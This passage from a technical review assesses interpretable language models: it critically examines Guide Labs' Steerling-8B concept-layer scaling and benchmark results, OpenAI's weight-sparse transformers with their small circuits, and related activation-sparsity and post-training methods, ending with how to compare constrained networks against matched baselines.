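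| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 × 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer adds a small, fixed offset and no penalty that grows with scale. The offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss would change with compute. With ten times the compute, loss falls about 2 per cent further with concepts than without for next-token models, and about 4 per cent further for diffusion models.

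Part of this catching up is an artefact, as they acknowledge. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the concept layer takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This puts the small constrained models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases. The lower limits in the last column are not evidence that concepts improve prediction, because the intervals are wide and overlap within each pair.

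The paper describes the comparison as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but that range depends on including Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no unconstrained counterpart. The budgets in the table span a factor of about 50, and the interpretable and unconstrained models in a pair both cover only about a tenfold range. The evidence against a growing penalty is therefore direct within that tenfold range and extrapolated beyond it.

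Steerling-8B tests whether small constrained models predict the performance of a large one. A plain power law predicted a loss of about 2.25. A more elaborate fit to the small models predicted 2.61, which was much closer to the actual loss of 2.72 but still too low. An unconstrained version of the model might have reached a lower loss or a similar one. Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 graphics processors about 21 days, which helps explain why nobody has trained an unconstrained version.

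### Comparison with other developers' models

Madsen and colleagues also compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size from other developers, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
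| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10 per cent below the average of its peers, as the paper reports, but nearly 16 points below the best of them. After instruction training, it scores about a quarter below the average. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, is ahead of it by 10 points before instruction training and 21 after.

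These differences don't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and training methods. Some of the shortfall comes from known mistakes. Guide Labs masked too much of the text late in pretraining, which lowered scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also included little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens reversed much of the loss. The comparison models also date from 2023 to 2025, so these results are little guide to how an interpretable model would perform against the best models of late 2026.

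### How much passes through named concepts

Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction training. For each prediction it calculates

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where the bars mean that negative points count as positive ones. The measure pools named and unnamed concepts, so a high value is compatible with names explaining very little. If named concepts supplied 0.5 points, unnamed ones 6.5 and the remainder 1.0, the contribution would be 0.875, but names would account for only 6 per cent of the total. Opposite contributions can also inflate it. With 5 points from named concepts, −5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder, the contribution is 0.91, although the first two cancel and the remainder supplies the whole score.

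The names are fairly good. Guide Labs showed annotators the words most typical of 100 concepts without saying what the concepts were. The annotators judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and to be incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second round, people rated the system's labels at 3.98 out of 5 on average and labels written by other people at 3.50. The company also asked a language model to rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name, and the base model averaged 3.77 out of 5.

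Another test is whether strengthening a concept changes what the model writes. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model rated the concept's presence in the resulting text at 1.25 and the text's quality at 1.06. Describing the concept in the prompt of an earlier version of the model had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Direct intervention therefore makes the concept more prominent but the prose worse.

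Madsen and colleagues found that their interpretability measures improved with scale. They chose those measures, trained the model partly on them, and ran the tests themselves for a company with a product built on the model. They explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer can show that football raised the score of "goal", but the layers below it, which detected football, are as opaque as those in any other network.

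Outside evidence is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling-8B in a test of whether internal representations can help correct a model's mistakes. According to its title, mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors". The paper describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of how well the layer works on other subjects.

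### Networks with most connections removed

Weight-sparse training constrains the whole network instead of one late layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

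The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and connections that can do the task while everything else is frozen at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where that output determines which closing mark the model predicts.

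A circuit for nested lists allowed a harder test of the explanation. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an unfamiliar error is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. However, the researchers had picked their examples because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

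Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Their 16-fold advantage comes from comparing models with equal loss, but a sparse model given only the same compute as an ordinary one would predict much worse. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists the same limits on scale and compute.

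They also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one alongside it, with links that translate between the two models' internal signals. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed which mark the ordinary model produced. They call these results preliminary, but if the method works at scale, people could keep using the unconstrained network and use the sparse one to explain it.

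### Outside tests and cheaper methods

An outside researcher has replicated the main results and questioned what they mean. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the circuits do not match the computation in the full model. This mismatch can occur because the search favors any small circuit that does the task when the rest of the network is frozen, even if the full model normally does it another way. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing neurons at their averages is an imperfect check.

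*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single connections instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. The zero weights need no explanation, so a large share of all the weights can be understood individually, unlike in ordinary models.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce a model's performance less than removing connections does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active for any token. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate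 it. The guesses were correct 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent by chance.

The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per block to reach that loss, so the constraint cost an eightfold increase in width. Across 35 models, the loss roughly followed

1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width relative to the narrowest model and K the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and widening the blocks by a factor of about 2.3 recovers it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large interpretable models may therefore not have to sacrifice performance. The formula comes from very small models, though, and simple stories are much easier to predict than the text that Steerling-8B learned from.

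Researchers can also add a constraint to a trained model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes many of the links between tokens after ordinary training while preserving the original loss. The original model serves as an exact baseline, with the same data and training history, so researchers don't have to train a separate one.

### What a matched network can establish

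Whether to match the two networks on compute or on loss depends on the question. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much the constraint lowers performance at equal compute, which Guide Labs measured on its smaller models. A scientist who wants to know whether the constraint makes a network's internal workings simpler needs two networks with the same loss, as in the OpenAI study. If the losses differ, the constrained network might have smaller circuits only because it has learned less. In either case, the training data must also match.

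Two networks with the same loss can differ in ability. When Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B, the loss levelled off in the second half of the run, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A developer should therefore compare an interpretable network with an unconstrained one on the tasks that matter as well as on loss.

Equal loss also does not show that anyone understands the constrained network. The two story models of Korznikov and colleagues had the same loss, yet one had far more describable neurons than the other. Comparison with a matched baseline can show that a constraint did little harm to performance, but finding out whether it was useful requires testing the explanations. Researchers could show some people Steerling-8B's concept contributions and others only its input and output, then ask both groups to predict how the output will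 change when someone edits the input. If the first group does no better, the concept layer has done little harm to performance but has not helped them understand the model.
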